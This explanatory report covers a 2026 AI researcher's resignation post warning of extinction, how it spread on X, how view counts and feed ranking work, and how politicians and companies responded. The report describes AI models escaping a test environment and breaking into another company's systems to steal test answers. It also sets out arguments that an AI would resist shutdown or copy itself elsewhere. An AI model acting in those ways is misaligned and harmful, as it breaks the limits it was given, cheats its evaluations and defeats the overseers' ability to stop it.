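# Viral Warnings of AI Extinction: How They Spread, Whom People Believe, and What Changes Public Opinion

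## What is the warning, and how does a post reach the public?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. The debate about it goes back to online forums of the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). For a long time it stayed mostly among researchers and enthusiasts, but since 2023 open letters, resignations and social media posts have brought it to a much wider public. The best-documented case is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. His announcement on X drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

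### The extinction claim

The warning is that companies are on course to build AI systems more capable than people, and to build them faster than anyone learns to control them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of this for years, describes the danger this way in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) and adds that with current methods the result would be catastrophic.

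*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains the two technical ideas on which the argument rests. Misalignment means that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that stay hidden until the system has more autonomy. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so that each generation may arrive sooner than the one before. Roughly, the argument is that people set a system a goal and it finds a route to the goal that nobody wanted. A weak system that does this is a nuisance, but one that can break into computers, acquire money and design viruses could do far more damage. It would also have a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot reach its goal once switched off. It could harm people without hating them, simply because they were in the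 way. If AI systems are by then designing their own successors, there may be little time to notice the fault and correct it.

Something like the first step of this story has already happened. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. People disagree about how much this tells us about the risk of extinction. Optimists reply that people and governments usually fix problems as they emerge, and that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and run physical things. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling the AI through which everyone gets their information. In Gulf News' *A look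 at AI doomsday scenarios*, the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade dismisses the doomsday arguments as science fiction. The lack of detail is a problem for those who give the warning, and Coxon himself has admitted that he finds specific scenarios very hard to convey. Believers tend to answer that someone who loses to a much stronger chess player could not have named the winning moves in advance either.

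Experts disagree widely about the probability. The most quoted figure, 10%, comes from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In its latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of the respondents gave 25% or more, and another quarter gave 1% or less. The essayist Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes this spread to mean that outsiders have no consensus to trust. Answers also varied widely in the previous round, in 2023, when the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk also asked 241 language models the question. Their answers clustered around 10%, plausibly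 because the models repeat what people have written, including published polls. Someone who checks a warning with a chatbot may therefore find more agreement than exists among people.

The 10% also covers outcomes short of extinction. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent control of machines would give a high answer too. Scher leaves out disempowerment when he tells TVW that the median view is about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and its sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies.

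Other surveys use other definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates from a panel of AI experts of the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Sudden extinction would also count, so a consistent forecaster cannot consider it more likely than that. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, while others called the evidence very weak, and still others said that nobody knows enough to give a number.

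### Warnings before September 2026

Many others had issued warnings before Coxon. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. It now has 31,810 signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Later that month, he and the heads of three leading labs signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns,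 saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 over fears for a world "in peril", though not from AI alone, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development, though they did not ask for a pause. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the day the letter came out.

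### The path of one post

Suppose a researcher with 5,000 followers on X writes that AI may kill everyone. X shows the post to some of those followers in their feeds, the scrolling lists of posts that users see when they open the app. A few of them repost it to their own followers. Up to this point, the audience depends on who follows whom.

X also shows posts to people who follow neither the author nor anyone who reposted them, if its software predicts that those people will react. Amplification is anything that carries a post beyond its author's followers, including reposts, feed ranking and press coverage. When a post spreads widely, people who don't follow the author soon make up most of its audience.

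Journalists also use X, and a post that spreads fast enough becomes a news story. The Associated Press published *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) the day after Coxon's announcement, and according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his posts soon dominated headlines and cable news. This coverage reaches people who have no account on X. It also reaches politicians, who may comment because they or their voters are worried, or because a reporter has asked them. According to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. A senator's remark becomes another news story, and some people who see it look up the original post on X, which adds to its views.

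The order can vary, and a journalist or a senator may be among the first to repost. But no one at any step has to establish whether the claim is correct. Followers share a post because they know the author or find it striking, and the software chooses what to show based on predicted reactions. A reporter can check within a day whether Coxon worked at Anthropic, but checking whether AI will kill everyone is much harder.

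### What a view count measures

X shows a view count under most posts. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who views a post adds to the count, wherever they see it and whether or not they follow the author. Repeat views can count, so a person who looks at a post on the web and then on a phone adds two. Authors also add to the count when they look at their own posts. X mentions no minimum reading time, so a view is best understood as one display of a post on a screen, whether or not anyone reads it.

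A count of 100 million views therefore does not mean 100 million people. If each viewer saw a post twice on average, the audience was 50 million. If they saw it four times, it was 25 million. The public counter does not show the number of distinct viewers, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer. Reporters still confuse views with viewers. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg, who begins with 100 million views, later writes of 100 million accounts. Adding up the views on a thread, which is a series of linked posts, overstates the audience further, because each post has its own counter and a person who read the whole thread is counted once for every post.

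The view count also leaves out people who were not logged in, heard the post on television, saw a screenshot of it somewhere else, or saw it embedded in a news article. Embedded views seem to have counted when the company introduced view counts in December 2022, judging by the rules quoted in Firstpost's *Twitter starts showing how many views tweets get*, so comparisons between posts from different years need some care. The view count is roughly an upper limit on the number of logged-in people who saw a post on X, but not on the number who heard about the warning.

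Likes, reposts and replies measure how many users responded to a post. Zeteo reproduced one post from Coxon's thread with its counters at the time, which showed 24.1 million views, 119,000 likes, 13,800 reposts and 1,320 replies. That is about one like for every 200 views, one repost for every 1,700 and one reply for every 18,000. Elon Musk, who owns the platform, said when view counts began that over 90% of its users read without posting, replying or liking, so a reader's silence shows neither indifference nor agreement. Even a repost is ambiguous, since people also repost things to mock them.

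### Reach, belief, sincerity and truth

Arguments about viral warnings often go wrong because people use evidence about one question to answer another. The four questions are how many people saw the message (reach), whether they accepted it (belief), whether the speaker meant it (sincerity), and whether the claim is correct (truth).

How far a warning spreads, whether people believe it, whether its author is sincere and whether it is true are separate questions. Suppose an engineer resigns from the company that runs a dam and posts that the dam will burst before spring. The post gets 50 million views, but a pollster finds that hardly anyone in the valley below believes it. The engineer is sincere and has moved his family uphill, but he has misread a gauge and the dam is sound. Now suppose instead that a rival company paid him to write the post and he privately thinks the dam is safe. He is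 then lying, but the dam will burst because of a crack that nobody has found.

Each question needs different evidence. View counts are imperfect evidence of reach, for the reasons described above. Measuring belief requires asking people what they think, preferably before and after they see the post, and comparing them with people who never saw it. Sincerity can be judged from what the speaker gave up, what they said in private and who, if anyone, paid them. None of this settles whether AI will kill everyone, which depends on facts about AI systems and the people trying to control them.

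Lichtenberg warns against taking a post's reach as a sign that it is true, using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of the availability cascade. In a cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

People also judge whether a warning is true by the motive behind it. The Los Angeles Times describes some cynics who think AI companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors, and Guerrero-Saade says such talk helps the companies recruit. Both could be right about the motive, and the danger could still be real. A warning can also be sincere but mistaken. The Nordic researchers, for example, cannot all be right, even if they are all sincere.

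The four are not entirely independent. If someone with inside knowledge gives up a good job over a danger, that is some evidence that the danger exists, and a warning cannot persuade people it never reaches. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, and better evidence is unusually hard to get for the extinction claim. Everyone in the valley will know by spring whether the warning about the dam was right. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, so survival would not show that the estimate was wrong, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check it.

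## What happened after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026?

Jacob Coxon was 27 and little known outside his field when he resigned. He is a British researcher with a background in mathematics who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a new AI model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent about three years in the industry, nearly all of it at OpenAI, and said in Axios' *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and left because he had come to think that no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

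### The exclusive and the thread

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, just before 8 p.m. Eastern time according to The Daily Wire, the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive by Amrith Ramkumar, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Coxon told Ramkumar that colleagues had begun to talk of "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Coxon posted on X 18 minutes after the exclusive appeared, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). People who resign publicly often brief a reporter first, but critics soon cited the exclusive as a sign of staging.

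The thread had seven posts. In the first, Coxon announced his resignation and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost everything.) Reporters repeatedly quoted his claim in the third post that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sound measured in the press "express fear privately".

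Much of the rest of Coxon's post was about why the companies carry on regardless. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic staff understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He objected to a private company launching the endgame from its Slack, the office chat service, and wrote that a remedy might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he also asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

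Coxon's famous line is a claim about what AI developers believe, which other developers can confirm or deny, and it does not quantify the danger. In interviews, he went further and gave his own view. LBC's *Trump dismisses call for AI slow-down* quotes him as saying there is "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

Coxon did not accuse either company of a particular misdeed. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he never called their safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the corners it would have to cut later. So he was mostly calling the companies irresponsible for taking part in the race at all. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*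 reports that he acknowledged he had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

### Colleagues agree in public

Anthropic researchers began to reply the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one.

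Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone, but he gave the probability as his own. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), however, Ramkumar paraphrased him as saying that "we" put the chance above 10%, and the presenter, Geoff Bennett, attributed a figure of roughly 10% to Coxon. Coxon's line was about the end of this decade, while Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, so we can't tell from his estimate how likely he thought extinction was by 2030.

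Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, he said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, who also worked on safety at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton said on Friday 11 September that he had resigned two weeks earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’* (2026). Of the three, only Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company when they backed Coxon.

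People outside Anthropic also expressed concern. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to an irreversible loss of control and that most people could die. That week, OpenAI announced that he was joining the board of its nonprofit foundation.

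Other researchers disagreed. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, said he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere but that the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing. He also thinks that people inside the labs, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how everyone else sees the technology. If he is right, the replies from Coxon's colleagues are good evidence of what people at the labs believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

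### From 70 million views to 169 million

The post's view count rose fastest in the first day. On Wednesday 9 September, Bennett told viewers of the PBS News Hour that people had seen the post more than 70 million times. The same day, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views, and the interview with Axios reported over 115 million. The three figures presumably come from different hours. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that the post had passed 150 million views by Thursday afternoon, and paddo recorded 169 million on Sunday 13 September. The post therefore had about two-thirds of that total by the end of Wednesday, and it added fewer than 19 million views between Thursday afternoon and Sunday.

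By Sunday the opening post also had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or roughly one like for every 210 views and one repost for every 1,000. Zeteo reproduced the counters of one other post from the thread, which had about the same like rate but a lower repost rate.

No earlier resignation post had drawn nearly as many views. Jan Leike's post of May 2024 drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg, so Coxon's had about 28 times as many. Mrinank Sharma's post of February 2026 reached roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours. Forlini reported 150 million views for Coxon's post when it was about 44 hours old, some 150 times as many as Sharma's at nearly the same age. The gap in people reached may be smaller, since a post that dominates X for days probably appears repeatedly in the same person's feed.

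### Interviews and company statements

Coxon did not answer the Associated Press, but within days he had spoken to Axios, Wired, Time and CBS News. By Wednesday he had a Wikipedia article. He told Axios that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He told CBS that people could not simply unplug a dangerous system because it might already have copied itself to other computers, according to the Los Angeles Times. When Wired asked why his warning had attracted wide attention after so many similar ones, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped from test environments. Gizmodo, which collected these interviews, adds that he was thinking of becoming an independent commentator or working for an auditor or regulator.

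Anthropic did not comment at first. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI bringing "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", and that it was building models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. The statement neither confirmed nor contradicted what Hubinger had written.

OpenAI said on Wednesday that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because it worried that AI could speed up its own development. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that week that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a coordinated slowdown in a blog post on the Sunday before Coxon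 resigned.

### Washington

The reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included members who seldom say much about AI, as Rozen reported for Reuters on 10 September. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat sometimes mentioned as a presidential candidate, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent OpenAI letters asking about its escaped agents. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

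Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development, and he called senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". He had already supported a pause before Coxon's post. The Journal's exclusive mentioned a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, introduced the week before, that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of models until a regulator had set rules.

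Ted Cruz, the Republican who called the risk "scary as hell", was a less predictable ally. He said on the television programme *The View* that he too was working on a bill, about catastrophic risks, with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". The post drew new statements and letters within two days, but the main bills that politicians pointed to predated it.

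The Trump administration was mostly dismissive. On Thursday 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He said the post gathered all the existing fears into "one well-written tweet", and that the market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael was not neutral about Anthropic, because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with the company over safeguards on military use of its models. He said the same day that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. But according to The Next Web, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that Anthropic must put off its planned stock market listing until someone had investigated the claims.

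Reporters asked President Trump the same Thursday whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that his concern was losing to China. The Los Angeles Times reports that in another exchange that week he said "it's going to be fine" because there would always be something to stop the machines.

### Amodei replies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out a three-part plan. Independent evaluators would get permanent access to AI companies' systems on the same terms as employees, firms in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards, and governments would cooperate internationally on the risks. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, replied that "Dario is right" but did not explicitly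 commit his own company to the same scheme, according to LBC.

On Sunday Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed mainly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In paddo's view, Amodei accepted Coxon's premise and then repeated the argument Coxon had resigned over, that Anthropic should stay in the race because others would run it worse. But Amodei was also asking for rules that would bind his competitors, and a company can consistently want everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone if it expects its rivals to carry on.

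Trump rejected the call the same day, during a visit to Ireland. AFP's *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026) reports that he complained of "very negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and describes the remarks as an attack on critics who wanted firms to slow down. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026), published the next morning, quotes him insisting that AI would bring "more good than bad".

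### What was different this time

Coxon's message was much like Leike's and Sharma's, and several people who had given such warnings before him were more senior. Many other things had changed together, so comparing view counts is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

Coxon's resignation itself differed from Leike's and Sharma's. They had both worked on safety, while he had helped to build the models. He had worked at both of the companies he criticised, and he said he was leaving the industry. Leike's best-known complaint was about one employer's priorities, but Coxon wrote about everyone dying within the decade. Colleagues still in their jobs then endorsed what he had written, and one of them gave a number. paddo says such resignations are usually met with silence from inside the company.

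The news had changed too. Over the summer, within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Huamani. A system escaping its developers' control was still hypothetical to readers when Leike resigned in 2024, but by September 2026 it had recently been in the news, with a named victim. Lambert adds that OpenAI's results in mathematics had made the technology look more powerful to people outside the industry. On the day Coxon resigned, Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI.

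The public was also angrier about AI, largely for reasons unrelated to extinction. People objected to the data centres that run AI systems, mainly because they might raise electricity bills. Lichtenberg notes that data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. Opposition first became a majority view in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. In the first quarter of that year, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict data centre construction.

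## Why does one warning spread further than another?

Jacob Coxon's own followers could have made up only a small part of his audience. Reposts and X's software must have brought in most of the rest. Their effects overlap because the software also determines how many people see a repost.

### How X ranks a feed

X opens on the For You feed, which uses engagement ranking. The software predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, repost or linger on each post, and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement first. X published a new version of the code in August 2026, the month before Coxon resigned. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the weights X gives to different reactions. This code is probably the closest outsiders can get to the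 system that ranked Coxon's post.

When a user opens the app, the software gathers a few thousand posts, some of them from accounts the user follows. X (2026) explained when it updated the code in May how the software finds the rest. It converts the user's past activity and posts from across the platform into lists of numbers, and looks for posts whose numbers resemble the user's. The software then discards posts that are too old, come from blocked accounts or have already appeared on the user's screen. This last filter makes people less likely to have seen Coxon's post repeatedly in this feed, though a link or a quotation could still bring them back to it.

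A model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in about sixty different ways, from liking it to reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Social Media Today lists the main weights in the August code. The table applies some of them to an imaginary reader of a warning about AI, using made-up probabilities.

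| Reaction | Weight | Predicted probability | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.097 |

This reader is five times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, but the chance of a reply adds twice as much to the score as the chance of a like. The chance that the reader reports the post is only 1 in 10,000, yet it lowers the score by nearly as much as the chance of a like raises it. If the chance of a report rose to 1 in 2,000, the score would drop almost to zero.

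JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, explains that the weights apply to predictions about one reader, not to reactions that have already happened. The formula has no term for the number of likes a post already has. Social Media Today's description of the weights as points for each action is therefore misleading, and some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions get large weights partly because their probabilities are so small that they would otherwise hardly count.

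The software then adjusts the scores. It cuts the score by 25% for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and for reposts by accounts the user does follow. When the user and the author follow each other, it raises the weight on a predicted reply to an original post from 5 to 20, which should help posts that prompt replies from colleagues. It may also lift a post to around 15th place in a user's feed if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions. It keeps only the highest-scoring post from any one thread, so most people who came across Coxon's seven-post thread in this feed probably saw only one of its posts there.

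Even with the weights, outsiders can't recompute a particular post's score without the trained model and every reader's history. Gregor Wiedemann, a social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, thought an earlier release was less transparent than it looked. He pointed out in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that older code had openly favored Elon Musk's posts, whereas a trained model controls the selection in the newer system. The August release also left out the systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules.

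### What ranking promotes

The formula doesn't take a post's subject into account, but people respond to some subjects more than others. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences on Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. The researchers recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these in random order.

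The posts that ranking selected were angrier than the most recent ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings usually vary). They also expressed more anxiety, by 0.23, and more sadness, by 0.22. Among political posts, the gap in anger was 0.75. Ranking also made readers themselves angrier, by 0.27, and more anxious, by 0.12.

The users also said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Overall, they preferred the ranked posts slightly, by 0.06. But they wanted the ranked political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. So the feed was promoting political posts that people reacted to but would rather not have seen. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what each user said they wanted, the feed became less angry. It also became less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the user's political opponents. A feed built that way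 might show warnings about AI mostly to people who already worry about it.

Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and X has since replaced the ranking system they tested. But other research has found similar results. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a browser extension to compare what users saw with what the accounts they followed had posted, and found that the platform favoured emotionally charged and toxic posts.

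A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests how this happens. In September and October 2024, it compared the values that 715 American users reported with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that ranking favoured among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, plausibly because people reply to argue. A predicted reply raises a post's score whether the user is going to praise the author or attack him. If that is the explanation, those who replied to Coxon that his resignation was a stunt helped to show his post to more people like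 themselves. Epstein and colleagues say that experiments still have to test this mechanism.

Their results don't settle whether ranking helps or hinders a warning of extinction. Ranking slightly favoured posts about the security of society but slightly disfavoured posts about the welfare of all people, and a warning that everyone may die is arguably about both.

X's ranking rules also keep changing. In the 2023 code, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, and in August 2026 it counted ten times as much. On 20 October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had just announced two more changes, a model to predict more accurately how long people look at a post and another to find posts that they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much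 influence these will have. Jan Leike's 2024 post and Coxon's were therefore ranked under different rules, which may explain some of the difference in their view counts. Warnings posted since October may be ranked differently again.

### Emotional and negative wording

If ranking rewards reactions, wording that provokes them should spread further. The best-known evidence is about moral-emotional words, such as "greed", which express both a feeling and a moral judgement. By contrast, "fear" is only emotional and "duty" is only moral. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, William Brady and colleagues (2017) analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more expected retweets. According to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion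 in Controversial Events*, this happens because the moral part of such words signals which group the writer belongs to, and the emotional part gives readers a motive to share.

Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn disputed this in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They made up a deliberately silly rival theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z, and tested both theories on several sets of tweets. Counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting those letters. They argued that almost anything can correlate with retweets in a very large and noisy collection of tweets, so a correlation is weak evidence that the words caused the spread. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a new replication and a pooled analysis of many datasets, which again found a positive but smaller association. Some effect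 seems likely, but its size depends a lot on the topic and the analyst's choices.

The evidence on negative wording is also mixed. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that tweets about the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, got more retweets the more negative they were, while positive wording made no difference. But among tweets that linked to research on COVID-19, *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect. Perhaps people share science to pass on good news and share politics to complain. A researcher's warning about AI is partly science and partly politics, so either pattern could apply.

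Experiments are more informative, because they can change the wording and keep the story the same. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed about 105,000 headlines and 370 million impressions from Upworthy, a website that routinely showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Sad words also raised it, but words expressing fear lowered it slightly. This is some evidence against the idea that frightening people is enough to get their attention, although the study measured clicks on headlines, not reposts of warnings.

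These effects are small compared with the differences between actual warnings. An early count of Coxon's post showed about 131,000 reposts, 26 times the roughly 5,000 that Mrinank Sharma's resignation post had after 48 hours. Even if each moral-emotional word really caused 20% more reposts, Coxon's post would have needed about 18 more such words than Sharma's to account for the gap (1.2^18 ≈ 27), and a short post hardly has room for that many.

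### Why small differences can become large ones

Spread is a process of multiplication, so a small advantage can still matter a great deal. The early count showed 123 million views alongside the 131,000 reposts, or one repost for every 940 views. Suppose each repost brings the post k new views, and one in 940 of those views leads to another repost. Each round of views is then k/940 times as large as the one before. Call this ratio R. As long as R is below 1, the rounds shrink and add up to a finite total:

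total views = initial views × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = initial views / (1 − R)

If each repost brings 800 new views, R is 800/940, or about 0.85, and the total is 940/140, or about 7 times the initial audience. If each brings 900, R is about 0.96 and the total is 940/40, or about 24 times. An eighth more views per repost therefore makes the final audience three and a half times as large. When R is this close to 1, even rounding matters, and using one repost per 936 views instead of 940 would raise the second total from 24 to 26 times the initial audience. Once R reaches 1, the audience in the model grows without limit.

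Both cases fit the view and repost totals equally well, so we can't tell from the totals which is right. At 800 views per repost, the 131,000 reposts account for about 105 million views, which leaves an initial audience of 18 million. At 900, they account for 118 million, which leaves 5 million. Both initial audiences are much larger than a little-known researcher is likely to have had, so either something other than reposts gave the post a large early audience, or R was above 1 for a while and fell later.

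There is some evidence that R fell. Between the early count and the 169 million views that the blogger paddo recorded on Sunday 13 September, the post gained 46 million views but only about 33,000 reposts, or one for every 1,400 views. If each repost still brought 900 views, R was down to about 0.65 and the spread was dying out, probably because the people who wanted to repost it had already done so.

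The model assumes that audiences don't overlap, but the followers of one AI researcher often follow others. It attributes every later view to reposts, although ranking and news stories also bring in people who never saw a repost. The rate of one in 940 is an average over colleagues, who presumably reposted often, and strangers, who seldom did. The model also treats all reposts as equal, but one from an account with ten million followers can bring in more people than thousands of ordinary ones.

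*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Sharad Goel and colleagues, 2016) examined about a billion cases of people sharing news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter to distinguish two ways of becoming popular. In a broadcast, one account shares something with a huge following at once. In person-to-person spread, each person passes it to a few others, who pass it on again.

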